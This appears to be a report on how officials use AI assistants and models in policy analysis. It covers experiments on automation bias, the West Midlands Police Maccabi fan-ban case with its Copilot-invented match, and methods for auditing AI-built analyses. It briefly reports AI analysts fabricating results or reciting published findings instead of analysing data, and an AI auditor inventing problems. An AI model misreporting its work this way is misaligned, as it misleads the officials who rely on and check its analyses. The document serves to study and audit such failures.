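A study that counted only how many errors each official accepted would find no difference between the two officials. But the first official's errors roughly cancel out, while three quarters of the second official's favour the scheme. A general warning to trust the assistant less might help the first official, but the second could use it as a reason to dismiss unwelcome answers.

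Doubting a surprising answer is often sensible. An economist who has studied training schemes for 20 years should be suspicious of an estimate that one of them tripled earnings. Doubt becomes a bias when an official gives a prior belief, such as a stereotype, more weight than it deserves.

### Judging teachers in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for both deference and selective use of advice in three Dutch experiments. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to advice because it is automated, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

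Neither the 605 citizens in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second showed any sign of doing so. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this about equally whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Replacing a prejudiced adviser with neutral software would therefore not remove all the bias, because some of it comes from how people use the advice.

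The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. As in the first two experiments, they didn't favour the algorithm over the expert. The stereotype result did not replicate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination, because the experiment took place shortly after a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

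This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no pre-scandal results from civil servants for comparison. Civil servants may always have been less prone to this bias than other citizens, or may have recognised what the experiment was about. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from one sample of citizens.

The finding about automation bias is also limited, because comparing an algorithm with an expert shows only whether people trust software more than they trust a person. They could still trust both too much. The results are therefore compatible with the experiments in which people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, since most of those experiments didn't include a human adviser who gave the same answers.

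### Army cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, whose future work may include using AI advice in combat. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

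The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Both figures look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

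Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The comparison group made almost no distinction between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for the study, and the comparison group answered three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all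 of it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch, because the totals are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice. It is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust AI.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

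The experiment can't test for selective adherence, because a cadet has no reason to want the aircraft in a picture to be hostile. Expectations matter more in combat. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this. Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as a case of distrust in automation. It could equally be selective adherence, since the crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and had reason to expect an attack. To tell the two apart, we would have to know whether the crew would have believed the system if it had reported a fighter.

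### Scores and matches in real work

Officials sometimes catch a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a computer-generated risk score. They were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it showed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers could compare the score with the details of the call, but a minister reading a two-page submission has nothing similar to check it against.

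British police inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on facial recognition matches in a small number of cases and taken inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and required further enquiries. The algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. If officers were readier to believe a match that fitted a stereotype, as the Dutch citizens were with predictions about teachers, their bias and the algorithm's would reinforce each other. The inspectors' reported findings don't show whether this happens.

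In all of these cases, people received a score, a label or a match. A language model gives an official more ways to reach a preferred answer. The official can mention a belief in the request, which shifted the results of some AI analysts, or can simply ask again. Suppose an assistant supports the official's view in 30 per cent of its answers. An official who asks up to four times and stops at the first welcome answer will get one

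1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

of the time, if the answers are independent. An experiment that shows each person one fixed recommendation can't capture this. It also can't show what happens when an official copies part of an answer into a briefing and leaves out the rest.

### The match that never took place

West Midlands Police used a language model while making a case for a decision they had already recommended. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests and possible violence. On 16 October they told the city's safety advisory group, a forum of local bodies that advises on event safety, that they preferred a match without visiting fans. The group's chair then advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.

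The advice drew heavy public criticism, so the chair asked the police for a written report of their evidence. The group was to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October, but the ban remained in place.

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had the police inspectorate examine what the force had told the group. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector's letter to her, lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. One was a reference to a match between Maccabi and West Ham in London in November 2023, which never took place. Someone from the force told inspectors that it came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a language model had made up.

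Cooke doesn't attribute the other seven to AI. They concern disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | 1,200, according to Dutch commanders; about 2,000 in the force's own records |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | A mixture of several sources, wrongly presented as fact |
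| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan landed in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
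| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer, who suffered hearing loss |

All seven inaccuracies made the disorder, or the visitors' part in it, look worse than it was. Careless mistakes would normally make things look better in some cases and worse in others, although Cooke listed only some of the report's inaccuracies. Individual errors may have innocent explanations. For example, the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris, so somebody may have misheard or misremembered.

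### The finding of confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief, affected how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly it argued for it. At first, the force's plans reflected a real wish to accommodate the visiting fans. It changed its position after an online meeting with Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports, which did describe serious disorder.

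The force then failed to look for evidence against its position. It didn't speak to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), the government named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where matches had been more peaceful. The force also consulted local Jewish representatives only after making its recommendation. The speaker in the Commons concluded that the police had "sought only evidence to support their desired position". Cooke was more restrained, finding no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced any individual officer.

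The normal checks could have caught some of the errors. Some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said on 1 October, because nobody had recorded the meeting and the officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

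Public scrutiny may have made matters worse. In the research by Skitka and others, holding people accountable made them rely less on automated aids, but in Birmingham the demand for an explanation came after the police had publicly committed themselves. Cooke found that the main oral briefings to the group were largely accurate and that most of the inaccuracies were in the longer report written in response to the criticism. Some of them had appeared in a letter of 10 October, before the criticism, so pressure can't explain them all. But an official who has to justify a decision after announcing it has a reason to look for support, and an AI assistant can supply it quickly.

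The force also left out part of its reasoning. It had assessed the risk of widespread protests and knew that Maccabi's fans might themselves be at risk. But its press release mentioned only intelligence and past incidents such as the violence in Amsterdam, and the commander told officers that the decision was specifically about the visiting fans' behaviour. Cooke put this down to carelessness. Anyone relying on those statements would have had no reason to ask whether the fans could be better protected instead of banned.

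### Denials, and what happened afterwards

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. According to BBC News' *Why banning of Maccabi fans raises questions about police integrity*, senior officers told MPs twice that the force had not used AI. Cooke published a letter with contrary evidence on 14 January, but it doesn't establish that Guildford knew about the Copilot search. A chief constable could easily not know how a member of staff had looked up a fixture, especially in a force that kept poor records.

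Guildford stepped down that month (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*, 2026). His acting successor, Scott Green, accepted the inspectorate's findings in full, and the force suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. By September 2026 the force had said it no longer allowed AI in similar intelligence work (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

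The police conduct watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced on 26 August that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It sees an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. IOPC is examining whether Guildford failed to make sure that the document received proper scrutiny. The investigation is not finished, and IOPC stresses that disciplinary proceedings won't necessarily follow.

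### How much did the AI error matter?

The invented West Ham match probably contributed little to the ban. The safety group first advised against admitting Maccabi's fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the report containing the match. The oral briefing it heard that day didn't mention the match. In the written report, the sentence that Cooke quotes gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, and doesn't mention any violence. The case for the ban depended heavily on the seven claims about Amsterdam and hardly at all on that sentence.

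Two points count against this judgement. The IOPC says the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, which makes sense if the group did reconsider the matter from the beginning. Cooke thought the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. But he doesn't say when the Copilot search took place, and a match that never happened, with no reported trouble, would have been a weak reason for a ban at either date. AI may have contributed more than this one error, since the allegation against the staff member refers to "searches" in the plural.

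Overall, the case fits selective adherence better than blind deference to AI. The force treated human advice in a similarly one-sided way. It recorded a figure of about 2,000 officers from the Dutch briefing but used 5,000 in its report. People in the second Dutch experiment also followed advice that fitted a stereotype, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The West Ham sentence by itself is more ambiguous. It supported the ban so weakly that somebody may have trusted a search result without checking it, which would be ordinary automation bias. Showing selective adherence would require a Copilot answer that the force saw and ignored, such as an accurate account of a peaceful match in Greece. Cooke does not quote the prompt or Copilot's full reply.

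According to Police Professional, the inspectorate's full report recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify anything it produces. A person could have checked the West Ham match against a fixture list. On Cooke's evidence, that check would have removed one of the eight listed inaccuracies, and the group would still have read that Maccabi's fans threw people into a river.

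## How can an AI-built analysis be audited?

An auditor can catch an invented football match by checking a fixture list, but finding out what a conclusion depends on requires going back to the material that produced it. This takes about six steps. Researchers have tried most of them separately, mainly on academic data, but the full sequence is a proposal.

| Step | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
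| 1. Recover the prompts, code, data and logs | Studies have measured what reports leave out |
| 2. List each assumption and who chose it | Tried on a Dutch health estimate and, without the "who", on 223 football analyses |
| 3. Vary the assumptions singly and together | An established method in modelling |
| 4. Rerun with other models and an opposed brief | Tested on research data, mostly about immigration |
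| 5. Compare the verdict with a rule fixed beforehand | Experiments show the problem; the remedy is a proposal |
| 6. Plant known errors and count how many reviewers find | Common in research; a proposal for government offices |

### Recovering the record

An auditor needs the prompts (including any standing instructions), the code, the data as the AI analyst received them, and the session log. In the Veterans Affairs tool, for example, the 10,000-character limit appeared only in the code. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

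The final script is an incomplete record, because an AI analyst may run and discard dozens of specifications before writing it. Someone who reviews only the final report can't see this selection, and most of the belief-driven immigration analyses passed such a review. A log of every specification can expose it. If the log contains 100 specifications and the report mentions one, the auditor can compare that one's result with the other 99.

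Logs can also reveal results that did not come from the data. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some AI analysts reported results they had made up. Others repeated the published findings of the football study from their training data instead of analysing the records. A repeated finding can look plausible because it may be close to what a real analysis would give. Their AI auditor therefore read full transcripts, which show whether the code produced the reported numbers. If an assistant repeated a published finding about a well-known type of training scheme, a ministry that had only the report could mistake an old figure from another country for a finding about its own trainees.

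### Who chose each assumption

The auditor then lists the assumptions and records whether each came from the person asking, the AI or the data. A Dutch case from long before AI assistants shows why the origin matters. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute to assume the association was causal and estimate how many cases the lines would cause. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year.

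Other researchers later worked back through the calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which the report had never stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by their likely influence on the answer. The assumption ranked highest was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had built into its question. The workshop also found that the most problematic assumptions were in figures the institute had taken from other disciplines, so an auditor who checked only the institute's work would have missed them.

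The same exercise for the flood wall might begin like this:

| Assumption | Who chose it | Where the auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The only alternative to the wall is doing nothing | Department | The letter to the consultancy |
| A discount rate of 3.5 per cent | AI assistant | A cell in the spreadsheet |
| Benefits begin in the first year | AI assistant | The formula for present value |
| The wall prevents 6 million of damage a year | Data source | An earlier flood survey |
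| Damage will not grow as the climate warms | Nobody | Nowhere, because the model has no input for it |

The department can explain why it left out the marsh. If someone asks the assistant about the 3.5 per cent in a new conversation, it will give a reason, but that reason is a new guess, not a record of what happened. The assumption in the last row is the hardest to find because only someone who knows about floods would notice what is missing.

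Saltelli and colleagues describe a scale for scoring how well founded each number is, with "crude speculation" at the bottom. Assumptions that are poorly founded and strongly affect the result deserve the most attention. In the power-line study, the assumptions with the largest expected effect were also the worst founded.

An auditor also needs to check how the analysis defines what it measures. Jacobs and Mulligan, in The Regulatory Review, suggest asking whether a measure captures the whole idea, whether it agrees with other accepted measures, and whether using it will change what it measures. For the dashboard that ranks two districts, an auditor could compare the ill-health score, which comes from doctors' records, with a household survey. The auditor could also ask whether doctors will record more illness once funding depends on the score.

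### Choices that a checklist misses

An auditor can work quickly from a standard list of choices, such as exclusions and control variables, but the list will miss any choice that nobody thought of. *ForkSCOPE* instead builds the list from the code, using language models to chart the choices in 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data.

A model first marks which lines of each script contain a decision. It links each decision to the sentence in the report that mentions it, if there is one. It then merges decisions that do the same thing under different names. If a match is uncertain, it keeps the decisions separate, because a wrong merge would make the analysts seem to agree more than they do.

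Finally, it groups rival options into *forks*, each of which is one question with several possible answers. Two options belong to different forks if a competent analyst could do both in one script. For example, an analyst can adjust for both a player's position and his league, so these belong to different forks. But an analyst who leaves out players with no skin-tone rating can't also fill in the missing ratings, so these are rival options at the same fork.

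The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which *ForkSCOPE* reduced to 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were both common and contested, a manageable number for an auditor to examine. Bertran and colleagues' checklist had eleven main decision points, and *ForkSCOPE* recovered at least ten of them. But 60 per cent of the decision points it found most often had no counterpart on the checklist.

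The chart also needs checking. Claude models read scripts that another Claude model had written, so they could overlook the same things. About 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, but this rate roughly doubled when a different Claude model read the scripts, and nobody has established which reading was right. Ten repeats of the grouping stage gave roughly 281 to 317 forks, although a second full build reproduced all 40 of the forks that more than ten analyses had reached. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that some forks combined the choice of which variables to include with the choice of how to transform them.

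*ForkSCOPE*'s figures for other studies need checking too. It gives a review pass rate of 86 per cent for Bertran and colleagues' analyses, but their preprint gives 67 per cent. The pass rate in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* is 86 per cent, so *ForkSCOPE* probably attributes that figure to the wrong study. Its figure for the share of decisions outside Bertran and colleagues' checklist comes from their data files and isn't in the text of their preprint.

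### Sensitivity auditing

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each uncertain input. *Sensitivity auditing* extends this to the model's purpose, framing and unstated assumptions. Saltelli and colleagues argue that people can use mathematical models to confuse others, as a priest in Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed* tries to confuse a young man with Latin. The "Latinorum" in their paper's title comes from that scene.

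The method has seven rules. The left column closely follows their current wording in *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023). The flood wall questions are illustrations.

| Rule | A question about the flood wall |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does the model need 40 inputs, or do they mostly discourage questions? |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Which values did nobody mention? |
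| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Does a ratio of 1.41 make sense if the damage estimate could be a fifth too high? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Which input would an opponent of the wall change first? |
| Aim for transparency | Can residents open the model and run it? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Why a wall and not a marsh, and whose land will flood instead? |
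| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | What happens when several inputs change at once? |

Even a perfectly executed sensitivity analysis could miss a faulty assumption about how a system works. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for radioactive waste. Its safety model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of around three metres a year. The model had treated the rock as uniform although it had cracks, and trying every value in the original range would not have revealed this error.

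*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* extends the rules beyond models to any policy-relevant number, which would include the scores on a dashboard. Lo Piano and colleagues apply them to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. The organisers report a standard error for each country's score, but it doesn't cover the effect of leaving out pupils, such as recent immigrants and those with special educational needs. In past rounds, some countries left out more than the organisers' limit of 5 per cent of pupils.

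The evidence for sensitivity auditing is mostly case studies like these. They show that auditors can find questionable assumptions, but they don't compare decisions made with and without an audit. An audit can also discredit the builder's model. In a study of the possible cost of a nuclear accident, researchers listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions, and many of the people consulted then rejected the model as a policy tool.

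Opponents of a policy can abuse an audit as well. Tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking to fend off regulation, and some critics saw a 2006 White House proposal on risk assessment as an attempt to slow regulators down in the name of transparency. An auditor who lists 35 assumptions without saying which ones matter makes such abuse easier. The list becomes useful once someone has varied the assumed values and recorded how the result changes.

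### Eight versions of the flood defence

Suppose the auditor of the 100 million flood wall finds three inputs open to dispute. The discount rate could be 3.5 or 7 per cent, the wall could last 50 or 30 years, and it could prevent 6 or 5 million of damage a year. These make eight combinations:

| Discount rate | Life of the wall | Yearly benefit (millions) | Benefits today (millions) | Benefit-cost ratio |
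|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 50 years | 6 | 140.7 | 1.41 |
| 3.5% | 50 years | 5 | 117.3 | 1.17 |
| 3.5% | 30 years | 6 | 110.4 | 1.10 |
| 3.5% | 30 years | 5 | 92.0 | 0.92 |
| 7% | 50 years | 6 | 82.8 | 0.83 |
| 7% | 30 years | 6 | 74.5 | 0.74 |
| 7% | 50 years | 5 | 69.0 | 0.69 |
| 7% | 30 years | 5 | 62.0 | 0.62 |

Three of the eight exceed the cost, and the reported ratio of 1.41 is the most favourable. This doesn't prove that anyone chose it for that reason, because the assistant may simply have supplied the most familiar British rate.

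An auditor who changed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that only the discount rate matters. The wall still passes with a shorter life alone, which lowers the ratio to 1.10, or a smaller benefit alone, which lowers it to 1.17, but the two together lower it to 0.92 and the wall fails. Saltelli and colleagues compare the one-at-a-time approach to testing a scaffold by shaking one stair at a time. Lo Piano and colleagues found that most sensitivity analyses in economic studies of nutrition and public health use this approach.

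With all eight values, the auditor can also work out how much each input contributes to the spread. The discount rate accounts for 72 per cent of the variance, the lifespan for 12 per cent and the yearly benefit for 11 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent comes from interactions between inputs. These shares depend on the input values the auditor chose. If the two discount rates had been 3 and 3.5 per cent, the lifespan would have contributed the most.

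It is tempting to tell the minister that the wall has a three in eight chance of being worth its cost. That would treat all eight combinations as equally likely, which is another assumption. A British department has an official rate and no reason to give 7 per cent half the weight. At 3.5 per cent, the wall passes in three of four versions. If engineers put the chance of a 50-year life at 80 per cent and the chance of a 6 million benefit at 70 per cent, and the two are independent, the wall fails only when both turn out badly:

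0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

The chance of passing is then 94 per cent. If the auditor adds Britain's new rate of 3 per cent to the table, three of the four new versions pass, and the total rises from three in eight to six in twelve, even though there is no new information about the wall. A table like this is best for showing which combinations reverse the decision, so that officials can argue about whether they are realistic.

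### The m-value

Eight combinations fit in a spreadsheet, but an analysis of survey data can have thousands. Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate a large sample of such analyses and measure how unusual the reported result is among them. Their *m-value* is the probability that an analysis from a stated collection, with no major errors, would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies instead of the data.

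For a reported result *t*, the formula is

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of *t* or less) and (share with a result of *t* or more)

The doubling allows for results that are unusual in either direction. In an invented example, a ministry reports that its training scheme raised yearly earnings by £720, and 12 of 1,000 alternative analyses give £720 or more. The m-value is 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024. The flood wall's ratio of 1.41 is the highest of eight, so its m-value is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. No result in a collection of eight can have a lower m-value, so a small collection can't reveal an extreme choice.

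Miao and colleagues call their method of estimating m-values *Agentic Bootstrap*. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the data, and this one resamples the analyses. For the question of whether immigration affects support for welfare, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers fixed the dataset, the question and the unit for every result.
2. A language model wrote descriptions of three kinds of scientist, one against immigration, one in favour and one neutral.
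3. Twenty agents took on each description and worked through the same ten rounds as in the belief experiment, which produced about 6,000 specifications in total.
4. The agents logged every specification, including those they would never have chosen to report.
5. The researchers removed unusable results, and an AI reviewer removed specifications with major errors. This left 4,392.
6. The researchers placed each result reported by human teams among the 4,392 and calculated its m-value. They compared results by their distance from zero in standard errors.

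If the human results were random picks from this collection of agents' results, 5 per cent would have m-values below 0.05. Among 897 analyses from 42 teams, 13.5 per cent did, or about 121 instead of the expected 45. About 1.8 per cent were below 0.01. One team reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03 because about 1.5 per cent of the agents' specifications gave a result at least that negative.

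The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40 per cent of the human analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

Differences in method could explain some of it. An AI agent checked the agents' specifications and corrected their standard errors where necessary, but the human results were left as the teams reported them. A team that treated people in the same country as independent would probably have reported too small a standard error, which could put its result in the tail without any selection. About 20 per cent of the human specifications also used types of statistical model that the agents never used.

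The method also shows how much the choice of analysis matters overall. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while the average 95 per cent confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide. A minister who saw only one analysis and its confidence interval would therefore have seen about a third of that range.

### Whose analyses count as reasonable?

An m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection. Miao and colleagues gave equal numbers of runs to the three kinds of scientist. If they had left out the anti-immigration agents, strongly negative results would probably have looked more extreme. They also relied on a reviewer to decide what counted as a major error, and human reviewers given the same instructions often disagreed. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone has chosen.

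Reviewers can limit this problem by agreeing on what is reasonable before anyone sees the results. The viewer in *ForkSCOPE* shows which forks contribute to the variation in results but hides whether each option raises or lowers the results, so a reviewer has to judge the option on its merits. Its developers have not yet tested this with users. A department could similarly ask supporters and opponents of the flood wall to strike out indefensible inputs before it calculates any ratios. If both sides keep the 30-year life, neither can easily dismiss that figure later.

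A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong. If one analyst discovers that trainees missing from the tax records were unemployed and counts them correctly, that analyst's result may be both the most unusual and the best. A high m-value can be falsely reassuring if every analysis in the collection uses the same outdated default.

Rerunning the analysis with another company's model gives some protection against such shared blind spots. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with OpenAI's Codex, the human results came out in nearly the same order, and 93 per cent stayed on the same side of 0.05. The other 7 per cent are about 63 results, roughly half the number that Claude's collection had flagged. An office shouldn't rely heavily on a single m-value close to the threshold. Agreement between the two models can't rule out a mistake that both learned from the same textbooks.

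An opposed brief, such as a request for the case against the training scheme, also helps because it gives an agent a reason to try choices it might skip under a neutral brief. The auditor then lists the choices that only one side made. On the immigration data, a statistical model given only the choices could tell a specification with a positive result from one with a negative result 92 per cent of the time. An auditor with a similar list may therefore be able to tell which result an analysis's choices favour.

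The auditor can also test whether the AI analyst finds effects that aren't there, for example by shuffling the records of who attended the training. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks that make reasonable changes to an agent's input to test whether it can reliably tell a real effect from noise. On artificial data, the checks tracked the true strength of the effect. The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable their conclusions were, so asking an agent how sure it is can't replace rerunning the analysis.

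### Comparing the verdict with the rule

The auditor next needs a dated copy of the rule for reaching a verdict from the estimates. For the flood wall, the rule might be that the ratio must exceed 1 for every combination of lifespan and yearly benefit at the official discount rate of 3.5 per cent. The wall fails this rule because one of the four combinations gives 0.92. It would pass if only most of the combinations had to exceed 1, so the auditor needs the date to check whether the rule was chosen before the results were known.

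In the experiment that asked Claude Code to find support for a hypothesis, many plans had no rule, and most conclusions didn't quote one. If a rule exists, ordinary code can apply it instead of a language model. When a model has to make the judgement, the auditor can change the rule and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested systems that judge whether documents comply with regulations in this way. In many cases the model reached the right verdict even without the rule, so its accuracy didn't show that it was applying the rule.

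Two of the training scheme's six outcomes improved, so the auditor could lower the requirement from four improved outcomes to two. If the model still outputs "not supported", it is not using the rule.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Someone also has to check whether the reviewers would notice a problem. An office can put known errors into a copy of an analysis and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find six of ten planted errors, along with nine real ones. Their detection rate is about 60 per cent, which suggests that the analysis contains

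9 / 0.6 = 15

real errors, six of them still undiscovered. This is a rough estimate. With only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, and people who checked 50 of these contradictions judged that 34 per cent didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. If reviewers notice planted errors because the wording is odd, the office will overestimate the share of real errors they catch.

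Existing experiments mostly plant errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes overstated claims among its planted errors, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim of beating all of them. To test for hidden assumptions, an office could instead plant a defensible but undisclosed choice, such as changing the wall's life from 50 to 60 years without a note, and see whether anyone asks why. *DiscoveryAgent* offers a useful design for comparing methods of review, in which every reviewer gets the same altered paper and code but only some get an interface for auditing the work.

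AI auditors do well on some of these tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 24 flawed medical prediction models without seeing their code and found the planted flaw in 23. Three runs on the same prediction model always agreed, so repeating the audit added nothing. An ordinary script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. An office may not need a language model to find a known kind of error, such as a discount rate that doesn't match the official one.

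*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an audit can find hidden assumptions. It used AI models to look for mismatches between the written instructions for data-analysis tasks and the official solutions. One solution silently dropped some genes, and another adjusted for patients' sex although the instructions didn't mention it. The best single model exactly identified 13 of 24 problems that human experts had found, while five models together identified 20. The only problem that all five missed completely was an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". Some of the problems they only partly identified involved field-specific conventions, which supports including a specialist in the audit.

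An AI auditor can also report problems that don't exist. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that was asked to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could process, and made some up. An office should include unaltered files in the test and trace every reported problem to a line of code or text.

### What an audit costs

The 60 agent runs behind Miao and colleagues' m-values cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes each, which comes to about $100 in total and 15 hours if run one after another. The $100 seems to cover only the agents' analyses, so reviewing 6,000 specifications would cost extra. The same collection of analyses can be used to check every claim about the same question and data, so a department with five rival reports would pay for it only once. *ForkSCOPE* recorded $804 in model costs for its 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each.

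These sums are small compared with the nearly $1.6 million that Newfoundland and Labrador paid for its health workforce plan. People's time will usually cost more. Someone has to judge whether 17 contested choices are reasonable, and ranking the 35 assumptions about power lines took a workshop of experts. A small scheme won't justify that much work, but changing the three most doubtful inputs together takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. For the flood wall, that would be enough for an analyst to tell the minister that the ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.41.

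## Do government rules cover AI tools that only inform a decision?

Departments have little reason to pay for an audit unless a rule requires one. Britain has had rules for ordinary models for more than a decade, which it introduced because of a failed competition to run trains.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced plans to let the company First run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line for about 13 years. On 3 October the Transport Secretary cancelled the competition for the contract because of serious flaws in the process. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of its board, explains what went wrong.

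Train operators tend to have little capital and can go bust, so the department could require a bidder's owners to commit to a loan. Officials estimated the size of the loan with a model they had built for another purpose, to work out how an operator's payments should vary with the economy. The model ran through 500 economic scenarios and gave its results in real terms, which exclude inflation, but the loan amounts had to include it. At 3 per cent inflation, for example, £100 million in real terms becomes about £147 million after 13 years. Nobody converted the results, so the estimates understated the loans by nearly 50 per cent.

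A checker could have corrected that error. The model also contained a hidden assumption that revenue changes by 1.4 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the size of the economy. The department had told bidders it would use 1.8 when adjusting their revenue forecasts for risk, and with that figure the loans would have been much larger. Officials didn't share the model with bidders because they feared a legal challenge, so bidders couldn't discover the mismatch.

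The committee that set the loans then departed from the department's published method and treated the bidders inconsistently. Senior decision-makers and eventually a minister later received inaccurate reports of how the committee had reached the figures. Laidlaw saw no evidence that ministers knew about the flaws when they chose First.

### What the AQuA Book requires

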